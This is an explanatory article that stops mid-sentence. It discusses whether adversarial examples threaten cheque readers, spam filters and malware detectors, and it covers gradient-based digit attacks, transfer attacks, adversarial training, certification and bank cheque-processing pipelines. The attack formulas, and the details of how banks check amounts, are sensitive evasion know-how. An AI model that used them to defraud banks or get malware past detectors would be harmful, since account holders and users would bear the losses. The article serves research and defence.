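# Adversarial attacks on cheque readers, spam filters and malware detectors

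## What it means to fool a classifier, and the three standard cases

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. Banks use classifiers to read the handwritten amounts on cheques, email providers use them to keep spam out of inboxes, and antivirus companies use them to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a classifier get it wrong. Researchers who want to show that such inputs threaten security often use these three cases as examples. In them, the bank's software reads a cheque for a small sum as one for a large sum, a fraudulent message reaches its victim, or a malicious program passes as safe.

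The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning, and it has grown quickly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts more than 11,000 papers posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

### From an input to a decision

Most modern classifiers learn from examples. Nobody writes down for them what a 7 looks like. A small neural network for handwritten digits, of a design called LeNet, shows the steps, and Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describe one in detail. Its input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 numbers between 0 and 1, one for the intensity of each pixel. The network combines these numbers layer by layer, using adjustable weights, and ends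 with ten scores that add up to 1, one for each digit from 0 to 9. For a clearly written 7 the score for 7 is about 0.99 and the others are close to zero. The program then picks the class with the highest score. If $F_j(X)$ is the score of class $j$ for the input $X$, the rule is

$$\text{label}(X) = \arg\max_j F_j(X),$$

where "arg max" means the $j$ for which the score is largest. The weights come from training, in which a program compares the network's scores with the right answers for 60,000 labelled digits and adjusts the weights, round after round, to shrink the error. The highest score wins whatever the image shows. A photograph of a cat, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, would come out of this network as some digit or other.

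A spam filter or malware detector has only two classes, so it can use a single score, say from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the program acts. With a threshold of 0.9, a message that scores 0.91 goes to the spam folder and one that scores 0.89 goes to the inbox. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful inputs but produces more false positives (harmless inputs that the program flags), while raising it produces more false negatives (harmful inputs that the program lets through). If the scores of harmful and harmless inputs overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. An attacker only has to bring the score below the threshold, so a spam message that scores 0.95 can reach the inbox by dropping to 0.89, even if it still doesn't look much like ordinary mail.

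In a cheque reader, which has ten or more classes, the software can pass an image to a clerk if the best score falls below a threshold. A higher threshold means the bank pays clerks to look at more cheques that the software had read correctly, while a lower one lets through more misreadings. Each misreading moves the wrong sum between two accounts until somebody notices and reverses it.

For a mail provider, false positives are often the more embarrassing error. If a filter hides an invoice or a job offer, the recipient may never find out, whereas one more advertisement in the inbox is a nuisance. False negatives are more serious when the message is a phishing message, which impersonates a trusted sender to obtain a password. For an antivirus maker, both errors are serious. A false negative can leave a customer with an infected machine, and a false positive can disable a program that the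 customer needs, on every computer that runs the same version of the detector. A detector that wrongly flags only one clean file in a thousand would still raise 200 false alarms on a computer with 200,000 clean files. Vassilev and colleagues note that security applications such as the detection of new attacks need very low rates of both errors at once, and that trying to meet all these demands together leaves the models open to manipulation.

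### What counts as an adversarial example

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an adversarial example. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point this out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and define the term broadly, as any input that an attacker designed to make a model err. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition, limited to small changes to inputs that the model used to handle correctly. The most useful definition for cheques, messages and programs lies between the two. It covers any input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although its meaning or function is unchanged.

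The usual formal version treats the attack as a search. The attacker starts from an input $X$ and looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces the wanted class $t$:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(X+\delta) = t.$$

The double bars denote a measure of size, such as the number of pixels that differ. The appropriate measure depends on the object, and for a computer program the size of the change may hardly matter as long as the program still runs. The wanted class $t$ matters a great deal for cheques, because a thief depositing a cheque for 900 loses money if it is misread as 100. A spammer doesn't have to choose $t$, because a filter with two classes can only misclassify spam as legitimate.

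Nobody designs a classifier's ordinary errors. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (Graese, Rozsa and Boult, 2016) used a digit network that correctly labelled 98.96% of a standard set of 10,000 test digits and misread about a hundred that no one had tampered with. On cheques, such errors affect whichever customer happens to write an odd-looking 4, and they raise some amounts and lower others. An attacker chooses when an error happens and whether it raises or lowers the amount. The accuracy figure gives little warning of this because it measures performance on inputs that resemble the training data, not on inputs that an attacker has searched for.

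The definition also excludes poisoning attacks, which corrupt the examples a classifier learns from. All three standard cases are evasion attacks, which alter the input to a classifier that has already been trained. A spammer who rewords a message to get it past the filter is evading, while one who gets thousands of spam messages labelled "wanted" into the training data is poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues trace poisoning back to 2006, when researchers corrupted a system that generated signatures of computer worms, and to work on spam classification in 2008.

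Forging a cheque can look similar to an adversarial attack, but forgery also changes what a person reads. If a thief adds a stroke to a 1 to make it a 7, software that reports a 7 has read the digit correctly, as a clerk would. In an adversarial attack, the software reports a 7 but the clerk still sees a 1. Papernot and colleagues tested whether people could still read altered digits, using 349 participants recruited online. Participants named 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. They still named about 90% correctly when fewer than 14.29% of the pixels (112 out of 784) had been changed, but only 71% when the changes were larger. The difference between an altered digit and a badly forged one is therefore a matter of degree, at least for images of this size.

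Many papers require that a person see no difference between the altered input and the original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to meet that condition and found no compelling example. Spammers and malware authors write their own material, so nobody holds an original to compare it with. They must still preserve the payload, so that the message advertises and the program does its damage. A payee who wants to inflate somebody else's cheque is more constrained, since the handwriting is already on the paper and a clerk may look at it. In all three cases the attacker needs a realisable change, which is one they can make to the actual paper, message or program while keeping it working for their purpose.

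### How much the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute how its output responds to each part of the input. Few criminals have this knowledge of a bank's software. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly because they are the worst case, and a defence that holds against them should hold against weaker attackers. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs, each submission being a query, and see the outputs. Some systems return a score, which the attacker can use to check whether the last change helped. Others return only a decision, which makes the search harder. Many intermediate cases exist, usually called grey-box, in which the attacker may know, for example, the type of model but not its weights.

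Some systems are easier to query than others. An attacker can query a mail filter by sending a message to their own account and seeing where it lands, or an antivirus product by buying a copy and scanning a file. To query a bank's cheque reader, someone has to pay in a cheque, which is linked to a name and an account. Vassilev and colleagues describe the number of queries as the main difficulty of black-box attacks and report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

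An attacker can avoid most of those queries by working on a different model. An input that fools one model tends to fool others trained for the same task. This tendency is called transfer. The attacker trains a substitute, attacks it with full knowledge of its internals, and submits the result to the real target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes using 800 queries to train a substitute for each of two remote models, one on Amazon's cloud service and one on Google's. Adversarial examples made with the substitutes fooled the Amazon model 96.19% of the time and the Google model 88.94%. The substitute does not have to be an exact copy; in one of the paper's tests, it agreed with the target on 89.28% of labels. It can also be a different kind of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression, a much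 simpler statistical method, could each stand in for every type of classifier in the study except decision trees.

A black-box attacker knows more than the term can suggest. Biggio and Roli point out in *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 history of the field, that the attacker always knows what the system is for and must have some idea of what it examines. They give the example of a malware author who pads a program with instructions that never run. This may change the verdict of a detector that examines the file's contents, but it won't affect one that watches how the program behaves.

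### The three systems

A cheque states its amount twice, in figures (the courtesy amount) and in words (the legal amount). A cheque reader finds the box with the figures in a scanned image, separates the characters and passes them to a classifier that does much the same job as the digit network described above. In the standard scenario, an attacker adds marks on or around the digits of the courtesy amount that a person would ignore but that make the software report a larger number.

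A spam filter scores each incoming message on features such as its words, links and sender. Spammers were rewriting their messages to get past filters long before anyone spoke of adversarial examples. Biggio and Roli date the academic study of the problem to 2004, when two groups of researchers examined linear filters, which in effect add up a weight for each word in the message. A few well-chosen changes to the wording could get a message past such a filter without making the message hard to read.

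A static malware detector examines a file's contents without running it, while a dynamic one runs the program in a closed environment and records what it does. Most research on adversarial examples for malware detectors concerns static detectors that use machine learning. The malware classifier deployed in Gmail relies in part on a single neural network, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) shows that this network is vulnerable to adversarial examples that transfer from another model.

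### Where the cheque and malware scenarios come from

The cheque scenario appears to come from a single sentence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, November 2015). The sentence lists three "potential examples of adversarial samples in realistic contexts". The first is malware, slightly altered to evade a detector built on a deep neural network (a network with many layers). The second is a handwritten cheque, with its digits changed so that the network reads a larger amount than the one written on it. The third is a pattern of illegal financial transactions, altered to escape fraud detection. Papernot and colleagues tested none of these. They experimented on isolated digits and small colour photographs to study defensive distillation, a training method that was supposed to make networks harder to fool.

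Graese and colleagues are sometimes suggested as the origin of the cheque case because they discuss it at much greater length, but their paper dates from October 2016, eleven months later. They also criticise the claim that adversarial examples pose a security threat, which they credit to Papernot and colleagues. They use the cheque as their leading example of that threat, and conclude from an experiment that imitated scanning that adversarial examples against text are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat".

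The malware and spam cases have a longer history. Papernot and colleagues said that similar attacks had already taken place against classifiers that were not deep networks, and they expected attackers to carry them over to deep networks. Ten days after the distillation paper, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, by a largely overlapping group, named spam filtering and malware detection as uses of deep learning that give people a reason to cheat. In June 2016, *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* tested the malware scenario by applying the image methods to a neural malware classifier, arguing that a mistake there would have much more severe consequences than a mislabelled picture. The paper still called the use of neural networks for this purpose "hypothetical".

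By August 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* had shown that defensive distillation fails against stronger attacks. The examples that had motivated it continued to appear, usually in the opening paragraphs of papers on other topics. Gilmer and colleagues examined dozens of papers on defences and complain that these only occasionally mention a real-world case and almost never discuss one at length.

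### The argument in five premises

The argument that adversarial examples threaten cheque readers, spam filters and malware detectors has five premises, most of which can go unstated when an introduction makes the argument in one sentence. All five must hold for each system separately, so the argument could succeed for one system and fail for another.

The first premise is that an attacker can fool the model. This means that some inputs keep their meaning or function but still get the wrong label from the classifier that the bank, mail provider or antivirus maker actually uses, and that there is a workable way to find them. For a cheque, the wrong label must also favour the thief.

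**Premise 2 is that the attacker can make the change to the real object.** On a cheque, the change must be made in ink on paper, which then passes through a scanner. A changed message must still make sense to its recipient, and a changed malicious program must still run and do its work. This does not follow from Premise 1, because an attack can succeed purely numerically. Park (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, observes that many proposed attacks produce only a feature vector (the list of measurements a classifier takes from a file), not a program with those measurements.

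The third premise is that the attacker has enough access. This means the attacker knows the model's internals, can send enough queries without being cut off or caught, or can build a substitute close enough to the target for the attack to transfer.

**Premise 4: The error survives the rest of the process.** A classifier's output seldom decides the outcome alone. The bank may compare the cheque's amount in figures with the amount in words, or a customer may notice the wrong sum before the thief withdraws it. A phishing message that reaches the inbox earns the attacker nothing until somebody acts on it, and a program that gets past a static detector may still face one that monitors it while it runs.

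**Premise 5: The attack is more worthwhile than simpler crime.** After accounting for skill, time and risk, the attacker must gain more than the same person could by a method that involves no machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues apply this test to another popular example, a stop sign subtly altered so that a driverless car misreads it. Altering the sign takes expertise and may not fool the car in question, whereas anyone can knock the sign over without knowing anything about the car's software.

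## How a small change makes a network misread a handwritten digit

Researchers have tested the first premise, that an attacker can fool the model, most thoroughly on handwritten digits. Nearly all of these experiments use MNIST, the public set of 28 by 28 pixel digits used to train the LeNet network described earlier. Pixel values range from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink). Unless stated otherwise, the attacks below are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network's weights.

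### Why many tiny changes add up

The simplest digit reader is linear. To tell 3s from 7s, it multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b.$$

A positive score means 7 and a negative score means 3. Suppose an image has only four pixels, with values 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. The weights are 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, and the constant $b$ is zero. The score is 0.02 − 0.09 + 0.03 − 0.08 = −0.12, so the program reads a 3. If an attacker can change each pixel by 0.1, they raise the pixels with positive weights and lower the others. Each change adds 0.01 to the score, bringing it to −0.08, so the program still reads a 3.

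An image of a real digit has 784 pixels. If every weight is still 0.1 or −0.1, the same move adds 784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.84 to the score. An image that scored −3, which the usual conversion turns into a 95% probability of being a 3, now scores 4.84, or more than 99% for a 7. Some pixels can't change the way the attacker wants, since a blank pixel can't become any blanker. But even if half of all the pixels can't change, the score rises by 3.92, which is still enough to change the answer to a 7. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.28, while the attacker's changes shift it 28 times as far because each one raises the score.

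*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how small changes to many pixels add up in a linear model. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$ and the average size of a weight is $m$, the score of a model with $n$ pixels can move by $\epsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. The paper's linear classifier for 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% after changes of 0.25 per pixel.

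They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. The evidence for this is mixed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial example and found that the score of the wrong class changed almost linearly along the way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the separate linear pieces that make up a network's response, found more of them in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, and concluded that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. Both findings can be true, since a line made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight. But the second finding rules out the strict version of the theory, in which an image and its adversarial example lie on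 the same piece.

### Following the gradient

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but an attacker can still calculate how much a slight change in any pixel would change the output. The gradient is the list of these rates of change, one for each pixel. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the weights, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to attack both digit and malware classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They altered a 3 step by step until a linear classifier read it as a 7, limiting the total change to the equivalent of turning about 20 pixels from blank to full ink. They demonstrated this on one digit and gave no success rate. Their main experiment attacked a detector that identified malicious PDF files by counting structural keywords. Removing keywords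 could break a file, so the attack only added them. When a linear version of the detector was set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, adding five to ten keywords got almost any malicious file past it. An attacker who had no access to the detector's weights or training data, and trained a substitute on 100 files, did only slightly worse.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that every network studied, including those trained on MNIST, had adversarial examples for every image tried. The altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye, and many also fooled networks trained on entirely different examples.

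The search method in that paper was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network with weights $\theta$ does worse on image $x$ with correct label $y$. The symbol $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. "Sign" keeps only whether each pixel's gradient is positive or negative, so each pixel moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, whichever increases the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, a neural network misread 89.4% of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Twelve networks combined still misread 91.1% of digits altered to fool all twelve.

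This formula pushes a digit towards any wrong answer. A cheque thief needs a particular one, so the attacker would put the wanted digit $t$ in place of $y$ and subtract the step instead of adding it. A single step often misses such a target because the gradient changes along the way. The repeated version takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\big)\Big).$$

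The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which brings any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The full method is called projected gradient descent. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it on MNIST for 40 steps of size 0.01 with a limit of 0.3, starting from a random point within the limit.

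### Changing few pixels, or changing as little as possible

Gradient sign attacks alter nearly every pixel slightly. Papernot and colleagues, who ran the test with human readers, wanted to alter as few pixels as possible and didn't mind altering those completely. Their attack gives each pixel $i$ a value on a "saliency map" for the target digit $t$:

$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

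if more ink at that pixel would raise the target's score and would not raise the combined score of the other digits. Otherwise $S_i$ is zero. Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the program looks for the best pair, sets both pixels to full ink, and recalculates the map. It stops when the network reports the target digit or when it has used up its allowance of 14.5% of the pixels.

Papernot and colleagues made 270,000 attempts, trying to turn each of 30,000 digits into each of the nine others. They succeeded 97.1% of the time, and a successful attack changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Each attack took less than a second. Erasing ink instead of adding it worked only 64.7% of the time. The easiest digits to start from were 1, 7 and 9, and the easiest to reach were 0, 8 and 9. This would help a thief, because changing a 1 to a 9 adds more money to a cheque than almost any other change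 to a single digit.

Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest total change. Their attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{j\neq t} Z_j(x') - Z_t(x'),\, -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term is the squared size of the change $\delta$. In the second, $Z_j$ is the network's score for digit $j$ before it converts the scores into probabilities. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ is positive while some other digit scores higher than the target, and falls to zero once the target's score matches the highest of the others. The constant $c$ sets how much success matters compared with size, and the program searches for the smallest value at which the attack still succeeds. A larger $\kappa$ requires the target to outscore every other digit by a margin. This makes the change bigger but also more likely to work on another network.

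They also built one version that minimises the number of altered pixels and another that minimises the largest change to any one pixel. They used 1,000 test digits to compare these with earlier attacks, with a randomly chosen wrong digit as the target. The network they attacked was 99.5% accurate.

| Attack | What it limits | Average change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, two variants | Number of pixels | 45 and 56 pixels | 100% |
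| Carlini and Wagner | Number of pixels | 16 pixels | 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner | Total (Euclidean) change | 1.76 | 100% |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | Largest change to a pixel | 0.26 | 42% |
| Gradient sign, repeated | Largest change to a pixel | 0.19 | 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner | Largest change to a pixel | 0.16 | 100% |

A total change of 1.76 is about the same as turning three pixels from blank to full ink, or shifting all 784 pixels by 0.063. The saliency-map attack needed more pixels in Carlini and Wagner's tests than the 32 that Papernot and colleagues reported, partly because Carlini and Wagner set no cap on the change. Their results therefore include difficult digits that would have counted as failures under a cap.

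Defensive distillation, which these attacks defeated, had stopped earlier attacks by making the network's raw scores about a hundred times larger. This left gradients so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The adversarial examples still existed, but the earlier attacks could no longer find them. Carlini and Wagner had already shown this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), where a slightly modified saliency-map attack succeeded on 96.4% of images. Their newer attack needed to change 19 pixels on average to fool a distilled network, compared with 16 for an undistilled one.

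### Training on attacked digits

The defence that has lasted is adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues expressed it as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the change $\delta$ to each digit that makes the loss as large as possible without moving any pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The outer part is the training, which chooses the weights $\theta$ that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average ($\mathbb{E}$). In practice, the program attacks each batch of digits with projected gradient descent, adjusts the weights to read the attacked digits correctly, and attacks the next batch using the new weights. If the worst-case loss is small, no change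 within the limit can fool the network. But no attack is certain to find the worst case, so this training does not prove that the network is safe.

Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a form of adversarial training in 2014 that needed less computation, in which half the training loss came from one-step attacks. It cut the error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size had almost no effect. However, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against large one-step changes had no resistance to the repeated attack. They also found that robustness requires a bigger network. Their smallest networks, when trained against the repeated attack, gave the same answer for every image.

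Their main MNIST network read 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, it still read 89.3% correctly under the strongest white-box attack they tried, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. An ordinary network of the same design fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a single gradient step. Black-box attacks transferred from other networks never brought the main network's accuracy below 95.4%. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) cites a later attack that lowered the 89.3% only to 88.79%.

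Part of the reason is that almost every pixel in MNIST is close to 0 or 1. If an attack can change each pixel by at most 0.3, a blank pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a fully inked one can drop only to 0.7, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 removes the attack. Mądry and colleagues found that their network had learned something similar. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each cut off pixel values below a certain level. The network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the limit on pixel changes went above 0.3.

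Such a filter does not protect against an attacker who changes a few pixels completely, because a pixel that goes from 0 to 1 passes any cut-off. Schott and colleagues found that few-pixel attacks, and attacks that keep the total change small, needed changes no larger than those that fool an undefended network. They also found that converting the images to black and white worked nearly as well as adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues had reported good resistance to large total changes, but they had tested it with projected gradient descent, which relies on the gradient, and a cut-off flattens the gradient much as distillation did. Schott and colleagues also used attacks that need no gradient. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes how to train a network against several kinds of change at once.

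Adversarial training is still the standard approach, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), although it often makes a network less accurate on unaltered inputs. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, includes Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training among the baselines to beat.

Much of the recent work on MNIST concerns certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit alters the network's decision. Certified accuracy is the share of digits that a network reads correctly with such a guarantee. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out, it can never exceed accuracy under attack, so the network's true accuracy against all changes within the limit lies between the two figures. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (October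 2026) reported both figures for four networks on 300 digits, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. The network with the highest certified accuracy read 97.67% of the unaltered digits correctly and 90% under attack, with a guarantee for 88.33%. The corresponding figures for the weakest network were 82%, 62.67% and 61.67%. The paper's aim was to compare methods of proof, not to find the most robust network, so these aren't record figures.

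Certified figures also depend heavily on the method of proof. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), one method certified 88% of digits for a network trained to suit it and only 42% for another network of the same design, both at a limit of 0.1. The limits can also be hard to compare. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) certifies about 95% of the MNIST test digits at a limit of 0.3, but certification of this type usually limits the Euclidean size of the whole change, and a change of size 0.3 spread evenly over 784 pixels is only about 0.01 per pixel.

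### Ambiguous digits and confident readings of noise

An adversarial example has to keep its original meaning, but a digit's meaning isn't always clear. If an attacker gradually closes the top of a 4 until it becomes a 9, people disagree about some of the shapes in between, and those shapes have no correct label to compare with the network's answer.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, dealt with this by counting a digit as changed only if at least 70% of their human readers agreed on the same new label. They looked for changes that would alter what people read while staying within the limits that defences use. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used the difference between the two to guide its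 changes. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, 21% of the digits became different digits to human readers. With a limit of 0.4, 37% did, or 88% when a person made the changes by hand.

A network that gives the same answer everywhere within such a limit must therefore get some of these digits wrong. Tramèr and colleagues tested one with a certified accuracy of 87% at a limit of 0.4. Its labels matched those of human readers for 60% of the digits altered by the program and only 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate was valid, but it guaranteed the original label for images that now showed something else. In general, the more robust a network was by the usual measure, the more often its labels for these images differed from people's. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reported the same problem a year earlier.

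Handwritten digits of different classes are far apart, which had made a limit of 0.3 seem safe. *Cascading Robustness Verification* gives the distance between a training digit and its nearest neighbour of another class as about 0.737. But that figure covers only digits that people wrote, and an attacker can draw one that nobody has written. Schott and colleagues would accept mistakes on ambiguous digits. They would call MNIST solved once a model was at least 99% accurate and its adversarial examples looked to people as if they could belong to either class.

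Noise is a different problem because it has no meaning. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a network 10,000 images of random noise. For 98.35% of them, it assigned some digit a probability above one half, and that probability averaged 92.8%. It labelled nearly half of these images as 5s and none as 8s. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for such images deliberately and found some that no person could recognise but that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence. Carlini and Wagner started from a blank image, which their network classified as a 1, and altered it to produce unrecognisable images that the network classified as each of the ten digits.

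None of these images is an adversarial example in the sense used here, because no original meaning survives the change. The broader definition from Gilmer and colleagues would include an image that an attacker designed this way. The result matters for cheques because a cheque reader that sends only low-scoring images to a clerk may not send a smudge that scores 0.93.

### What separates MNIST from a cheque

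Each MNIST image contains a single digit, already cut out and centred. Cheque-reading software has to separate the digits itself, so an added mark may change where it cuts as well as what it reads. The attacks above don't account for this.

An attack that changes every pixel by 0.16 also relies on shades of grey. It would put a faint, precisely patterned haze over the paper, which nobody can draw with a pen. If the bank's software converts the scan to black and white, most of that haze disappears, although attacks designed for black-and-white images also exist. The saliency-map attack is closer to what a payee could do because it only adds full ink, but it does so at about 32 chosen points. If the 28 pixels span a centimetre of paper, each point is about a third of a millimetre wide, and the payee would have to place the ink with similar precision.

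These attacks set the network's 784 input pixel values directly. Carlini and Wagner's changes were so fine that rounding the values to the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image file slightly weakened the attack, though they had a further search that could repair this. On a cheque, the pen, the paper, the scanner and the software that resizes each character can each change the pixel values by much more than rounding does.

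## How banks read cheques, and how cheque fraud is committed

Before a digit classifier runs, other software has to turn the paper cheque into an image and find the amount. Afterwards the bank decides whether to trust the reading, a second bank usually pays the money, and the account holder may check the statement. The fourth premise, that the error survives the rest of the process, depends on all of these steps. The fifth, that the attack is more worthwhile than simpler crime, depends on how thieves already steal money with cheques.

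### From paper to a number

Many people now deposit cheques with a phone. *Digital Check Forgery Attacks on Client Check Truncation Systems* (Gjomemo, Malik and colleagues, 2014) describes how this worked in the apps of three large US banks. The customer photographs the front and back of the cheque, chooses an account, types in the amount and submits everything. Software on the bank's server reads the amount and the account details from the image, and the customer keeps the paper cheque. The Check 21 Act, a US law in force since 2004, allows banks to process the image instead of exchanging the paper.

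The box with the figures measured about 3 by 0.8 centimetres on one cheque and 296 by 87 pixels in the image, roughly ten pixels per millimetre. The apps did not always preserve that detail. One compressed a 700-kilobyte photograph to 80 kilobytes before sending it, and another requested a low-quality picture from the camera. Gjomemo and colleagues warn that heavy compression makes forgeries harder for a bank to detect. It should also blur the fine pixel patterns that many attacks on digit classifiers rely on.

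Cheque software commonly converts the image to black and white as well. Pixels darker than a chosen level become black and the rest become white, which removes most of the printed background and leaves the ink.

One well-documented design for the next steps dates from the 1990s, when researchers at AT&T and Lucent built a cheque reader around LeNet-5, a network of the same family as the digit reader described earlier. It read only the courtesy amount (the sum in figures). At each step it kept several possibilities open instead of settling on one:

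1. The program picked out rectangles that might contain the amount and gave each a penalty based on its position, size and shape. This is easy on a personal cheque, where the box has a standard place. On a business cheque, the date, the cheque number or a "not to exceed" sum can pass for the amount.
2. It cut the ink in each rectangle into pieces and considered the possible ways of grouping them into characters.
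3. LeNet-5 scored every group as each of 95 printable characters and as "rubbish", a class for marks that are not characters.
4. A set of rules removed any string that could not be an amount, such as one with two decimal points.
5. The program added up the penalties for each remaining reading and chose the one with the lowest total.

A low total does not make a reading safe, because a different amount may have a total that is almost as low. The program therefore also estimated the probability that its answer was right:

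$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\sum_{\text{paths that give the chosen amount}} e^{-P}}{\sum_{\text{all paths}} e^{-P}}.$$

A path is one way of locating, cutting and labelling the ink, and $P$ is its total penalty. Suppose three paths give three different amounts, with penalties of 1, 3 and 5. The system chooses the first with 87% confidence. If the second path's penalty were 1.2 instead of 3, the system would still choose the first, but with only 54% confidence. A bank with a threshold of 80% would accept the reading in the first case and send the cheque to a clerk in the second.

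Sending low-confidence cheques to a clerk makes the attacker's task harder than it was on isolated digits. The smallest change that alters the answer gives the right and wrong readings nearly equal scores, so the confidence is low and a clerk sees the cheque. The attacker needs a larger change that makes the wrong amount score well above the right one. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for this margin. The rubbish class should also help against meaningless smudges, since the developers trained the network to reject badly cut characters.

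In the 1990s, banks considered a cheque reader worthwhile if it read half of all cheques correctly and less than 1% wrongly, leaving the rest to clerks. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the AT&T and Lucent system read 82% correctly and 1% wrongly, and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had read 68% of the same cheques correctly and 1% wrongly, and rejected 31%, so the new system saved clerks' time but didn't reduce errors. Handwriting is harder to read, and error rates on MNIST are a poor guide to how well a system will read it, because digits in real applications are messier than those in MNIST. US banks began using the system in June 1996, and by 1998 it was reading millions of cheques a day. At an error rate of 1%, it would misread 10,000 amounts in every million cheques even without an attacker, so banks needed ways to catch wrong readings long before anyone worried about adversarial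 examples.

Banks and their suppliers publish little about the readers they use now. Choi, Paul and Singh (2026), in *CARLAR Influence*, give a recent account from inside a bank, the US firm BNY. General text-recognition services, such as Microsoft's Azure OCR, turn the image into characters but do not identify which characters are the amount. Engineers add templates and rules to find each field and check the result, and must update them as cheque formats change. A newer approach uses a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, to read both amounts from the whole image. Choi and colleagues describe sending doubtful cheques to a person as a possible safeguard, but do not say how many banks do this or at what threshold.

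Gjomemo and colleagues tested how two banks' servers responded when the amount typed in differed from the one on the cheque. The servers prompted them to enter the amount again. When they repeated the wrong amount, the servers accepted it provisionally, but the banks eventually credited the sum on the cheque, so the researchers inferred that a person had stepped in. Someone who wants the software to read a cheque for 100 as 900 would therefore have to type 900 as well, since typing 100 would create the mismatch that brings in a clerk. Having typed 900, they would find it hard to blame the software alone.

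### Why two readings are better than one

The legal amount (the sum in words) gives the bank a second chance to notice an error. Suppose one program reads the figures and another reads the words, and each is wrong on 1 cheque in 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

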